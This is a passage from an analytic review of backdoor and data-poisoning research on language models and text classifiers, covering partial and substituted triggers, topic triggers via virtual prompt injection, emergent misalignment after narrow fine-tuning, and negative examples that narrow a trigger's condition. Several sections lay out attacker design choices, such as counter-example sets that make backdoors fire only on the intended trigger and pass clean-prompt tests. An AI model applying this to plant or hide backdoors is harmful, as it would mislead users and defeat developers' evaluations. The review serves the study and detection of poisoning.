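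The paper contrasts this with image classifiers, in which part of a trigger is often quite effective. However, its results for another trigger, "Give your honest opinion", are closer to those of Yang and colleagues. On SST-2, "Give your honest" worked 90.68% of the time and "honest opinion" 87.94%, compared with 100% for the whole phrase. On IMDB, the same fragments worked only 46.52% and 32.98% of the time. Perhaps the shorter reviews in SST-2 contain less text to outweigh an incomplete trigger.

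Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from differences in the fragments tested. Yang and colleagues kept at least half the words in their film-review tests, whereas "seriously" is one word of three. Single words also differ in their effect. In another version of the "honest opinion" backdoor, "honest" alone worked on 51.53% of SST-2 reviews and "opinion" alone on 10.31%.

How the poisoned examples are labelled may also affect whether a fragment is enough. Yang and colleagues put the trigger into reviews from the non-target class and changed their labels, so the model had to learn a trigger strong enough to outweigh words like "boring". The FLAN-T5 fragment tests used clean-label poisoning, which puts the trigger into reviews that already have the target label. A model can classify those reviews correctly from their ordinary words, so it has less need to learn the trigger. In the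 logistic model, a fragment of a stronger trigger is more likely to cross the threshold.

Some evidence supports the first half of this account. With "Tell me seriously", 17 examples with changed labels produced a 96.94% success rate on IMDB, whereas 181 clean-label examples produced 72.94%. But the paper doesn't test fragments of the changed-label trigger. Labels also can't be the whole explanation, because "Give your honest" did well on SST-2 even with clean labels.

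Whether part of a trigger is enough depends partly on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor, triggered by the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in models from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. For each possible size, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and tested them on new prompts. Microsoft, where the team works, gives the opening bar followed by "DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might be enough.

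In Gemma-3-270m, even one token of the trigger phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high activation rates with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Susceptibility showed no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

The one-token result for Gemma is close to the 50% in the logistic model, but the similarity is probably superficial. Each word in the logistic model works half the time, whereas the Gemma figure is an average over different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the backdoor in Gemma, and the full trigger begins and ends with one. The average may therefore combine tokens that nearly always work with others that rarely do.

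The 1/n argument implies that longer triggers should be looser. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of trigger length, because the long triggers also differ from the short ones in their labels, models and fragments.

### When the words change or move apart

A backdoor can fire when a word in the trigger is replaced, as well as when part of the trigger is missing. In the FLAN-T5 study, "tell me earnestly" worked on 97.48% of SST-2 reviews and "tell me sincerely" on 90.68%, nearly as well as the original trigger. The paper's text also lists "solemnly" as a successful substitute, but its table shows a success rate of only 16.34%.

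These figures are hard to explain if each part of the trigger simply adds to the score. On the logistic scale, "seriously" alone raises the score by about 0.9 over the unpoisoned rate, and "tell me" with the ineffective "solemnly" raises it by about 0.6. Adding these increases predicts that "tell me seriously" should work about 32% of the time, but it works 99% of the time. Unless "solemnly" itself counts heavily against the target label, this model learned something much closer to a rule that needs both parts but accepts some synonyms for one of them.

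Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested the trigger "James Bond" on three models with two to three billion parameters. They changed the labels of the poisoned examples and evaluated the models on classification tasks that were not in the training data. Llama 3.2-3B gave the target label 86.76% of the time for the full name, 42.73% for "James" alone and 40.76% for "Bond" alone. The rate for an unrelated pair of names was about 20%, so each word had an effect on its own, but a weaker one than the full name. The other two models behaved similarly.

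Here addition would predict about 67% for the full name. The pair does better than that, and the reason seems to be that the words are next to each other. The team inserted neutral words between them at test time:

| Words inserted between "James" and "Bond" | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained with similar triggers as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.76% | 88.16% |
| 1 | 74.28% | 89.09% |
| 2 | 50.00% | 89.78% |
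| 3 | 45.14% | 87.21% |
| 20 | 43.72% | 86.43% |

In the model trained on one trigger, success falls to roughly the level of a single trigger word once two or three words separate the names. (Sivapiromrat and colleagues write that one inserted word is enough, but their table shows a more gradual decline.) With twenty words between them, the second name adds almost nothing to the first. Distance would not matter if the model simply counted trigger words. Reversing the names also reduces success considerably, unlike most reorderings of the Latin trigger in Gaperon.

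The right-hand column comes from a model trained on several triggers. The additional triggers were pairs such as "Jim Bar", chosen because their embeddings (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens) were close to those of "James Bond". Separating the two words of the trigger hardly affected how often it worked on this model, and "James" alone now worked 70.90% of the time. When the additional triggers were much less similar, "James" alone stayed at 43.00%, and separating the two words by twenty others reduced the full trigger's success rate to 45.73%. The similarity of the additional triggers, rather than their number, therefore seems to widen the range of prompts that set off the backdoor.

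Part of a trigger phrase may be enough because the training data don't determine the exact condition the model should learn. Examples with several similar names give the model evidence that the exact words don't matter, and a condition loose enough to cover all of those names will also cover many fragments and variants. It is unclear how far the condition reaches, because these models were tested only on the trigger names and their parts, not on unrelated names.

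## Why a behaviour tied to a topic spreads to other prompts

A behaviour meant for a single topic, such as Peru, turns up elsewhere for two reasons. The first is that nobody can list every prompt that is nearly about Peru, and an attacker's training examples can't cover them all, whereas a trigger phrase has a fixed number of fragments that a tester can list. The second is that a rule that always applies can be easier to learn than a rule with a condition.

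### Where a topic ends

Suppose an attacker wants the capital-city model to agree with wrong guesses about South American countries, and writes poisoned examples about Peru, Chile and Brazil. The ordinary examples, which have correct answers, are about France, Japan and Kenya. The model could learn the condition "South America", "Latin America", "the Americas" or "countries where most people speak Spanish or Portuguese". All four fit the data, but they give different results for Mexico, Guyana and Canada.

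How far the behaviour spreads then depends on how close the nearest ordinary examples are to the topic. A small model shows why. Give each prompt a similarity to the topic, with 1 for a prompt squarely on it, and let the score for the poisoned behaviour rise in a straight line with similarity. Training pushes the score to +4 at similarity 1 and to −4 at similarity c, where the nearest ordinary examples lie. A prompt with similarity s then has:

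score = −4 + 8 × (s − c) / (1 − c)

The logistic formula used for trigger words converts this score into a probability. For a neighbouring prompt with a similarity of 0.8, the results are:

| Similarity of the nearest ordinary examples (c) | Score of the neighbouring prompt | Probability of the poisoned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.4 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −2.4 | 8% |

The poisoned examples are the same in every row, and no row has a training example at 0.8. The spread changes only with how close the ordinary examples are to the topic. A real model doesn't reduce a topic to one number, but the same dependence should hold for any model whose behaviour changes smoothly between similar prompts.

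In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models learned a condition wider than the topic of their harmful training examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were for poisonous fish dishes. The models appeared well behaved under standard evaluation, but they gave misaligned answers at a non-trivial rate when a prompt related to fish or the sea. This rate increased with the share of poisonous recipes. The condition therefore covered questions with a maritime setting as well as requests for fish recipes. The behaviour had also broadened, from bad recipes to other kinds of misconduct.

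A behaviour may be especially hard to confine to a topic that overlaps with a lot of other knowledge. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) argues this about finance, where harmful behaviour appeared without its intended cue more often than in sports.

### When the general rule is easier to learn

The similarity model assumes that the training data contain ordinary examples. If they contain none, the data provide no evidence against a rule that applies to every prompt.

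Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain is called emergent misalignment. The behaviour also spread within medicine. The training questions came from ten medical topics, and the team saw no notable difference between those topics and two others held back for testing.

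The team weren't trying to plant a backdoor, but if we treat medical questions as the target set, the 40% is a very high rate of over-triggering.

The team tried to confine the misalignment to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Below that share, the model did not properly learn either the broad misalignment or the bad medical advice. Misaligned answers to general questions fell to zero only when the team diluted the bad advice one to twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

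A direct penalty on change outside medicine worked much better. The team had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a parallel one on a subject such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The training then minimised a sum of two terms:

loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual training loss on the bad medical advice, and D is the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on the non-medical examples. D measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. λ sets how much D counts. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

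The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training didn't produce it. With smaller penalties, some models also appeared to give no misaligned answers to general questions, but the misalignment returned when the team scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Training had added the general behaviour too weakly to show in the outputs, so a tester who checked only those would have judged it well confined.

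Turner and colleagues then asked why training prefers the general solution. They trained a narrow and a general version in each of three forms. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The others were two sizes of LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. All three forms acted on one layer, halfway through a 48-layer model. The team compared the versions in three ways:

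- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed to be larger to do their best, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general ones.
- **Robustness to noise.** They replaced a solution x with √(1 − ε²) x + ε y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. As ε grew, the narrow solutions got worse faster.
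- **Stability.** They took a narrow solution, removed the penalty and went on training. The model reverted to general misalignment.

Part of the efficiency gap comes from the experimental setup. The general version was trained to minimise only the medical loss, while the narrow one also had to satisfy the penalty, so its medical loss should be somewhat higher. The reversion is stronger evidence, because the narrow solution already gave bad medical advice at a high rate and could have stayed where it was after the penalty was removed.

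A model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical examples better than one that misbehaves only in medicine, which is still strange. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team suggested that the narrow version needs an internal "if medical" gate, which sometimes fails. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training answer, so confident failures raise it sharply even when they are rare.

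Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose the general model gives every training answer a probability of 60%. The narrow model gives 70% when its gate opens, but 0.1% when the gate stays shut by mistake, which happens on one medical question in twenty. The average losses are:

general: −ln 0.6 = 0.51

narrow: −(0.95 × ln 0.7 + 0.05 × ln 0.001) = 0.68

The narrow model does better on 95% of the examples but worse overall. With these numbers, a gate that fails more than about 2.4% of the time is worse than no gate.

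One reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a gate could always err on the side of opening. This is a fair objection to the explanation as it stands, which the team had not yet tested, but it also helps to explain over-triggering. When every training example is a bad answer to a medical question, the loss goes up if the gate stays shut on one of them, but there is no penalty if it would also open on a question about gardening. So even when a model does learn a condition, training favours a loose one.

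These experiments concern one kind of behaviour, which may be unusual. The team suspect that models already contain a broad and efficient representation of misalignment, which fine-tuning can strengthen, but they don't know why it exists. Models might have no comparable representation for a habit such as agreeing with wrong guesses about capitals, or they might have one in a general tendency to flatter the user.

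Some evidence suggests that the spread depends on what the model has already learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares six tasks in a synthetic dataset with five domains. The researchers measured how accurately a well-behaved model performed each task, then fine-tuned it on bad answers from a single domain and measured the effect in the others. The bad behaviour spread considerably further on tasks the model had learned well than on those it had learned badly. Perhaps a model that handles a task the same way in every domain has one shared mechanism to corrupt. However, the study covers only six tasks, and a badly learned task may also be harder to corrupt.

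### Virtual prompt injection and neighbouring topics

The standard design for a topic trigger is virtual prompt injection, in which the model responds to prompts on the topic as if they included an extra instruction. Das and colleagues call it the state of the art. The poisoned examples are ordinary prompts on the topic paired with slanted responses, and they contain neither the instruction nor a description of the topic. The model has to learn both the behaviour and the limits of the topic from these examples.

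Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, with poisoned ones. For each of three topics, they tested nine related subjects. The table gives the increase in the share of negative responses, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model. The nearest neighbour is the subject whose name has the embedding most similar to that of the topic's name, and the last column is the average over all nine subjects.

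| Attacked topic | Increase on the topic | Nearest neighbour | Increase on the neighbour | Average increase on nine neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 66.0 | DeepMind | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Joe Biden | 44.5 | Kamala Harris | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| abortion | 22.0 | euthanasia | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The slant is much weaker on neighbouring subjects than on the targeted one. DeepMind, another AI laboratory, was by far the worst affected of the 27 neighbours, yet the effect on it was only 8% of the effect on OpenAI. Negative responses about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, but with about 200 prompts for each subject, even that increase is just within the range that chance could produce. On some subjects, negative responses became less common. Those about capital punishment, for instance, fell by 2.5 points after the attack on abortion.

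A little of the spread is probably still real. Of the nine subjects related to OpenAI, responses about seven became more negative, and responses about none became less negative. Yan and colleagues also note that more similar subjects tend to be affected slightly more, although the pattern is loose. Negativity rose by 2.5 points for Pfizer but by 1.0 for Google, which has the more similar embedding.

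Their other attack used a harmless behaviour and seemed better confined to its topic. The model was supposed to insert a fixed print statement whenever it wrote Python code. It did so in 39.6% of its answers to Python problems and 3.0% of its answers to Java problems, which the team call negligible. If users asked as many Java questions as Python ones, 7% of all the insertions would be in Java answers. The true Java rate may be higher, because the team searched for the exact Python statement and would have missed the usual Java equivalent, `println`.

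On general instructions, the slanted models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.1 before the attack. These ratings did not cover slant.

The slant stayed close to its topic, while bad medical advice spread widely, even though "be negative about everything" is also a simple general rule. A model that followed that rule would have fitted Alpaca's training data badly, because 99% of the examples were ordinary instructions with ordinary responses. In the similarity model, a large and varied set of clean data is likely to include some ordinary examples fairly near almost any topic.

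Clean data can also weaken the backdoor on the topic itself. Yan and colleagues kept the poisoned examples about Joe Biden at 0.5% of the data and added normal responses to prompts about him:

| Normal examples added for each poisoned one | Negative responses on the topic | Rate expected from simple proportion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 0.5 | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 1.5 | 14.5% | 17.8% |
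| 2 | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The last column gives the rate expected if the model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, so that one normal example for each poisoned one halves the rate. The observed rates are close to these. Nothing in the prompts distinguished the slanted examples from the normal ones, so the model could not learn when to apply the slant and became less negative across the whole topic. In the Python attack the rate fell much faster, from 29.3% with no normal Python examples to 1.2% with two for each poisoned one.

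Das and colleagues conjecture that a trigger phrase changes mainly the weights connected with its tokens, whereas a trigger topic changes the model more globally. If so, a behaviour tied to a topic is more likely to spread than one tied to a phrase. Topic triggers did produce a stronger negative slant on average, but this evidence is indirect because the study did not examine the weights. The comparison is also uneven, because the strongest topic attack used responses from GPT-4 and all the other attacks used responses from a weaker model. The models with virtual prompt injection matched the original model's average score on a general knowledge benchmark, so any global changes did not harm general ability. The study did not test whether those changes carried the slant to other subjects.

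### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

A backdoor can also stay confined with far less clean data than Alpaca had. In *PoisonForge*, the average spillover was 0.47% with 1,000 clean examples alongside the ten poisoned ones. The most successful attack put the planted entity into 91.5% of poems. The clean examples came from 20 tasks and the spillover test used 50 others, so the models also behaved normally on tasks they had not trained on.

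Spillover differed widely between models. It averaged 1.38% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.33% for Mistral-7B, which together account for nearly half of the total across the twelve models. The other ten averaged 0.3%. In the worst configuration, the entity appeared in 6.6% of outputs on non-target tasks. The paper's abstract reports leakage below 0.5%, which is true of the overall average but not of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Yi-1.5-9B.

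Spillover was not higher in the models where the attack worked better, so it isn't simply a result of a model learning the behaviour too well. Mistral-7B had the lowest average success rate, at 25.9%, but the second-highest spillover. Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 46.5% and the lowest spillover, at 0.16%.

The models also generalised beyond the ten poisoned examples. When any year from 1970 to 2025 counted as the planted entity, the poisoned poems contained seven different years, and the fine-tuned models produced 39 on average. They had learned something like "put a year in". They generalised much less with people's names, producing only about seven after seeing three. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to years being a better-defined category, because they form a short, orderly list. So a model can generalise freely about what to insert while keeping fairly strictly to the task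 it was poisoned on.

The benchmark's low spillover is limited evidence about other training methods, because nearly all the results come from LoRA adapters. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights of three models instead, the average success rate was only 4.7%, so there was hardly any behaviour that could spread to other prompts.

The team also did not measure spillover from poems to the two most obviously similar target tasks, even though they had 500 prompts for each. These tasks were writing a story from a list of facts and writing a longer story from a summary of events. They would have made the spillover test much harder, and the similarity model predicts most of the spread there.

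### When unrelated prompts are at risk

A behaviour tied to a topic often appears on unrelated prompts when nearly all the fine-tuning data show that behaviour and it has a natural general form. Bad medical advice met both conditions, and training on it led to misaligned answers to two in five general questions. But in the attacks on Alpaca and in *PoisonForge*, where poisoned examples made up about 1% of a varied dataset, the behaviour rarely appeared on prompts far from the topic.

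The share of clean data can't be the whole explanation. In the medical experiments, bad advice spread to other subjects even when five-sixths of the data was good advice on those subjects. When bad advice made up one part in thirteen of the data, the models barely learned it even for medical questions, whereas one part in a hundred was enough for a model to learn the slant against OpenAI very well. The kind of behaviour probably matters, since a chat model's earlier training works against harmful advice more than against a critical tone or a year in a poem. But these studies also used different models, amounts of data and training methods, and none of them varied the behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

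A poisoned behaviour is more likely to spread to prompts on neighbouring subjects than to distant ones, so a low rate on distant prompts does not show that neighbouring ones are safe. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that the errors of poisoned classifiers spread to overlapping subjects and, at a lower rate, to the names of rival products. Similarly, the fish-recipe models passed the standard tests but failed when the conversation turned to the sea.

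## How counter-examples in the training data narrow the condition

An attacker can narrow a backdoor's condition with negative examples, which contain something close to the trigger but carry the normal response. For the capital-city model, one such example is a question that opens with "Quartz tally:", suggests Quito and gets the answer "Lima". Ordinary clean data cover only prompts with no trigger at all. Negative examples add prompts that contain part of the trigger, which rules out many conditions that would otherwise fit the data equally well.

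For a three-word trigger, 64 rules fit the training data if no example contains only one or two of the words. Each of these incomplete combinations that appears with a normal response halves that number. Including all three pairs leaves eight rules, and adding the three single words leaves only the rule the attacker wants, which fires when all three words are present.

For a three-word trigger, negative examples with only one trigger word may be unnecessary if the training data includes those with two. If the model adds up evidence from the words, and every trigger word counts towards the backdoor, then a prompt with one trigger word scores lower than a prompt with that word and another. Training the model to respond normally to the pairs therefore also stops the backdoor from firing on the single words. For a trigger of n words, the attacker then needs n kinds of negative example, each missing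 one trigger word, rather than 2ⁿ − 2. A four-word trigger needs four kinds rather than fourteen.

In the three-word logistic model, negative examples for the pairs raise the weight from 8/3 to 8 and move the bias from −4 to −20. The scores and probabilities change as follows:

| Trigger words present | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 (98%) | +4 (98%) |
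| 2 | +1.3 (79%) | −4 (2%) |
| 1 | −1.3 (21%) | −12 (under 0.001%) |
| 0 | −4 (2%) | −20 (practically zero) |

Negative examples also require that removing any one word lower the score from at least +4 to at most −4, so each word needs a weight of at least 8. Weights of 12, 0 and 0 no longer fit the data, because removing a word with zero weight would not change the score.

### Why negative examples must cover both labels

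In a classifier, counter-examples can create a new fault while removing the old one. Suppose the attacker wants film reviews containing the trigger to be classified as positive, and inserts a fragment of it, such as "with my friends", into unfavourable reviews only, leaving their labels unchanged. Every training review that contains the fragment without the full trigger is now negative. The model can learn to associate the fragment with the negative label, and will then misclassify favourable reviews that contain it. Yang and colleagues warn that this makes the fragment the trigger of a second backdoor. Their remedy is to insert the fragment into favourable reviews too, so that it does not predict the label.

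The false triggered rate would not detect a model that labels every review containing the fragment as negative. It covers only reviews whose correct label is not the target, so such a model would score 0%. A tester also has to check favourable reviews that contain the fragment.

Something similar can happen when a model writes answers. If every training question that opened with "Quartz tally:" contained a wrong guess from the user, the capital-city model could learn to contradict the user after that prefix, even when the user is right.

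### The narrower film-review backdoor

Yang and colleagues used negative examples to build a narrower backdoor, called SOS. Its trigger is the presence of three words from the original trigger sentence anywhere in the same text. They put all three words into a tenth of the reviews without the target label and changed those labels to the target. As negative examples, they put each pair of trigger words into a tenth of the reviews of each label and left those labels unchanged. The table compares SOS with the ordinary backdoor, which uses the whole sentence and no negative examples. Twitter and Jigsaw are collections of tweets and online comments that the classifier checks for toxic language.

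| Dataset | ASR, whole sentence | ASR, SOS | Average FTR, whole sentence | Average FTR, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97% | 95.66% | 63.85% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 99.50% | 99.98% | 55.23% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 98.54% | 97.18% | 72.02% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.00% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw | 99.49% | 98.50% | 99.23% | 10.27% |

The false triggered rate falls by at least 50 percentage points on every dataset, while the attack success rate barely changes. A version with four trigger words did about as well, with average false triggered rates between 4% and 11%.

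Negative examples may not be the only reason the rate fell. SOS starts from a finished clean classifier and adjusts only the embeddings of the three trigger words. The other words in a fragment, such as "I have watched this movie", therefore have no more influence than they had in the clean model. In the whole-sentence backdoor, training could give weight to any of those words. Yang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so their results do not show how far the rate would fall with negative examples alone.

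Trigger words still have a small additive effect in SOS. On all five datasets, fragments with two trigger words activated the backdoor more often on average than fragments with one. The gap was widest on Jigsaw, at 11.9% against 7.9%, and narrowest on IMDB, at 8.7% against 8.1%. The comparison with an unpoisoned classifier suggests that much of the remaining rate on IMDB is probably ordinary classification error, but the other datasets have no such control.

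The narrower condition can also be easier to destroy. Yang and colleagues took poisoned models and trained them further on clean data from a different dataset:

| Poisoned on | Further clean training on | ASR, whole sentence | ASR, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 96.06% | 94.23% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 96.01% | 40.21% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 99.97% | 99.94% |

They suggest that a model retains a fixed sentence better than a set of independent words, and that the Amazon backdoor survived because Amazon's data include more film reviews than Yelp's.

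The logistic model gives a possible reason for the fragility. If further training shrinks every word's weight by a fifth and leaves the bias unchanged, the full trigger's score in the model trained with negative examples falls from +4 to −0.8, and the backdoor fires only 31% of the time. In the model trained without them, the score falls to +2.4 and the backdoor still fires 92% of the time. The score falls further in the first model because its condition needs a large contribution from every word. But SOS lost its effect in only one of three transfers, so the weakness is not general.

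### Two words in different parts of a prompt

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to language models with more than six billion parameters and compared training with and without negative examples. In their emotion task, the trigger is "instantly" in the instruction together with "frankly" in the message, and the attacker wants the model to answer "joy". The table shows how often LLaMA-7B answered "joy" when triggered examples numbered 10% of the original training set. The last three columns differ only in their negative examples.

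| Test prompt | Unpoisoned model | No negative examples | Single words only | Single words and misplaced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full trigger | 16.50% | 100.00% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| "instantly" alone, in its place | 2.29% | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| "frankly" alone, in its place | 2.41% | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| "frankly" alone, in the instruction | 2.33% | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| both words in the instruction | 2.97% | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
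| both words in the message | 2.81% | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
| both words, places exchanged | 2.49% | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

Without negative examples, the model learned to answer "joy" whenever a prompt contained "frankly", and "instantly" had no effect. This corresponds to the logistic model with all the weight on one word. Accuracy on clean prompts was 91.77%, compared with 91.97% for the unpoisoned model, so a test on clean prompts would not have revealed that the backdoor needed only one of its two intended trigger words.

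Negative examples with a single trigger word trained the model to require both words, but not to require them in the right places. When both appeared in the instruction, the model still answered "joy" 44% of the time. Huang and colleagues had to add negative examples with both words in the wrong places to bring every rate down to that of the unpoisoned model.

The model generalised to some prompts it had not trained on. In the middle version, swapping the two words rarely triggered the backdoor, although no negative example covered that case. In the final version, a single word in the wrong place had no effect, also without negative examples of that case. It would have been hard to predict that single-word examples would suppress the backdoor for swapped words but not for two words in the same part of the prompt.

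A narrow condition takes more triggered examples to learn. When these made up 1% of the training set, the full trigger worked 99.87% of the time without negative examples, 39.60% with single words as negative examples and 28.10% with the complete set of negative examples. At 3%, all three versions reached about 100%. With too few negative examples, part of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In another model, GPT-J-6B, halving the number of negative examples raised the activation rate for "instantly" alone from 3.44% to 35.11%.

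More poisoning did not always raise the attack success rate. When triggered examples rose from 3% to 5%, with a matching increase in negative examples, the rate for LLaMA-30B fell from 96.53% to 50.27%. It then reached 100% at the 10% level. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had temporarily learned the negative examples too well, so that the trigger words suppressed the behaviour.

The complete set contains five counter-examples for every triggered example. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then distributes it, so this ratio is no obstacle. An attacker who can slip only a few hundred texts into another developer's data would have to use most of them as counter-examples or accept a backdoor that fires on more of the wrong prompts.

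### When the model cannot see the difference

A negative example can narrow the condition only if the model can distinguish it from a triggered one. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, shows what happens when it can't. Its two-part triggers combine some text in the user's question with a small patch in the image. Without negative examples, the text alone was usually enough to set off the backdoor. The researchers then added two negative examples for each triggered one, each containing only the text or only the patch.

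The results below are for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B and two harmless behaviours, which are refusing with a fixed sentence and adding a fixed sentence to a normal answer.

| Patch in the image | Behaviour | Text only, before | Text only, after | Full trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random noise, changing position | refusal | 100.0% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| random noise, changing position | added sentence | 99.3% | 42.6% | 45.6% |
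| optimised pattern, fixed corner | refusal | 100.0% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| optimised pattern, fixed corner | added sentence | 100.0% | 0.2% | 96.8% |

Negative examples worked as the attacker intended when the patch was an optimised pattern, so that the text alone nearly stopped triggering the backdoor. When the patch was random noise, they mostly weakened the backdoor, which fired almost as often without the patch as with it.

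This is probably because LLaVA barely detected the noise patch. When the benchmark used the patch alone as the trigger, at the same 1% poisoning rate, neither behaviour ever appeared. If a model doesn't detect the patch, it can't distinguish triggered examples from text-only negative examples, which have different answers and appear in equal numbers. It should then give the poisoned answer about half the time, with or without the patch. Averaged over the benchmark's five behaviours, the rates were 42% without the patch and 46% with it.

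The slant against Joe Biden faded in the same way when Yan and colleagues added normal answers about him. Counter-examples have to differ visibly from the triggered prompts to narrow the condition; otherwise they weaken the behaviour itself. If the trigger is a topic such as OpenAI, normal answers about DeepMind should therefore help confine the slant to prompts about OpenAI, whereas normal answers about OpenAI would only weaken it.

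### A trigger split across a conversation

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one part of the trigger in the user's first message and the other in the second. The model was meant to refuse with a fixed sentence only after both parts had appeared. Their negative examples were conversations that paired just one part, which they call a half trigger, with a normal reply. They tried three kinds of trigger: rare letter strings, the names "John" and "Jeff" in front of the messages, and strings found by automated search.

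Mistral-7B learned a fairly narrow condition. Across nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate, the full trigger worked between 79% and nearly 100% of the time. Half triggers worked less than 10% of the time, except for one case at 10.99%, which the paper's text does not account for. The team did not train a version without half triggers in its data, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a condition but not how much these negative examples contributed.

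Llama-3-8B did much worse with the same kind of data, and one half trigger produced the refusal 59.83% of the time. Not all of the refusals were responses to the trigger. In the worst case for clean prompts, the model refused 36% of conversations with no trigger and 38% of those with a half trigger, so the refusal had spread to prompts in general and the half trigger added almost nothing.

Each negative example contained one half of the trigger, once, and Tong and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on conversations with the first half in both messages. With names, it refused less than 0.3% of the time. With rare strings it refused in 19% to 74% of conversations, and with searched strings in 6% to 76%, depending on the poisoning rate. A model that counts trigger strings would also refuse when one string is repeated. For example, suppose each string adds 8 to a bias of −12, and the model refuses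 when the total is positive. One string scores −4 and two different strings score +4, which fits all the training data, but two copies of the same string also score +4. The model may have avoided this error with names because language models already treat John and Jeff as different people.

The backdoor also worked when the two halves were swapped, in 70% to nearly 100% of conversations. Tong and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives the attacker more freedom. Huang and colleagues count a similar result as a false activation and train the model to avoid it. Whether a prompt is a near miss therefore depends on which prompts the attacker wants to trigger the backdoor.

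### Training without any clean data

All of these models also trained on many prompts without a trigger. A model would seem to need them to learn that the behaviour is conditional. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, as Saxena describes it, 3% of the training examples were harmless facts about Adolf Hitler in a special format, and the other 97% were normal. The model became broadly misaligned, but only when a prompt asked for that format. The large share of normal data might have taught it to limit the misalignment to those prompts.

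Saxena removed the normal data altogether. The fine-tuning set consisted of 1,247 pieces of bad medical advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. The test used eight general questions, such as what the model would do as a world leader, with and without the instruction. GPT-4o judged the answers. Similar experiments with bad advice on sport and finance followed. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers without the instruction and then with it:

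| Model | Medicine | Sport | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0%, 22.8% | 2.50%, 25.00% | 16.25%, 40.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2%, 13.0% | 1.25%, 8.75% | 13.75%, 21.25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0%, 12.2% | 2.50%, 26.25% | 6.25%, 32.50% |

In medicine, the misalignment appeared almost only when the instruction was present, although the fine-tuning data contained no normal answers. Adding examples of good medical advice without the instruction changed little, and misalignment rates were then 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. When models were fine-tuned on the bad advice without the instruction, 9.5% to 23.5% of their answers to the general questions were misaligned, so the instruction made the misalignment conditional more than it reduced it.

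This is surprising, because when every training example contains the trigger, the data provide no evidence against a rule that applies to every prompt. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already answers well, and changes it only as much as needed to fit the examples.

The logistic model can reproduce the effect. Let the bias start at −4 and the three weights at 0, so that the model is well behaved on every prompt, and train it only on prompts with all three trigger words. Nothing in these data distinguishes the bias from the weights, so training raises all four by the same amount. To reach +4 on the full trigger, each must rise by 2:

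| Trigger words present | Score | Probability of the poisoned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 | 98% |
| 2 | +2 | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% |

The behaviour is eight times as common with the trigger as without it, even though every training prompt contained the trigger. A longer trigger widens this gap, because more of the change goes into the weights on its words and less into the bias. With a fifteen-word trigger, each weight and the bias rise by only 0.5, and the behaviour appears on 3% of prompts without the trigger. But prompts with only twelve of the fifteen words still produce the behaviour 92% of the time.

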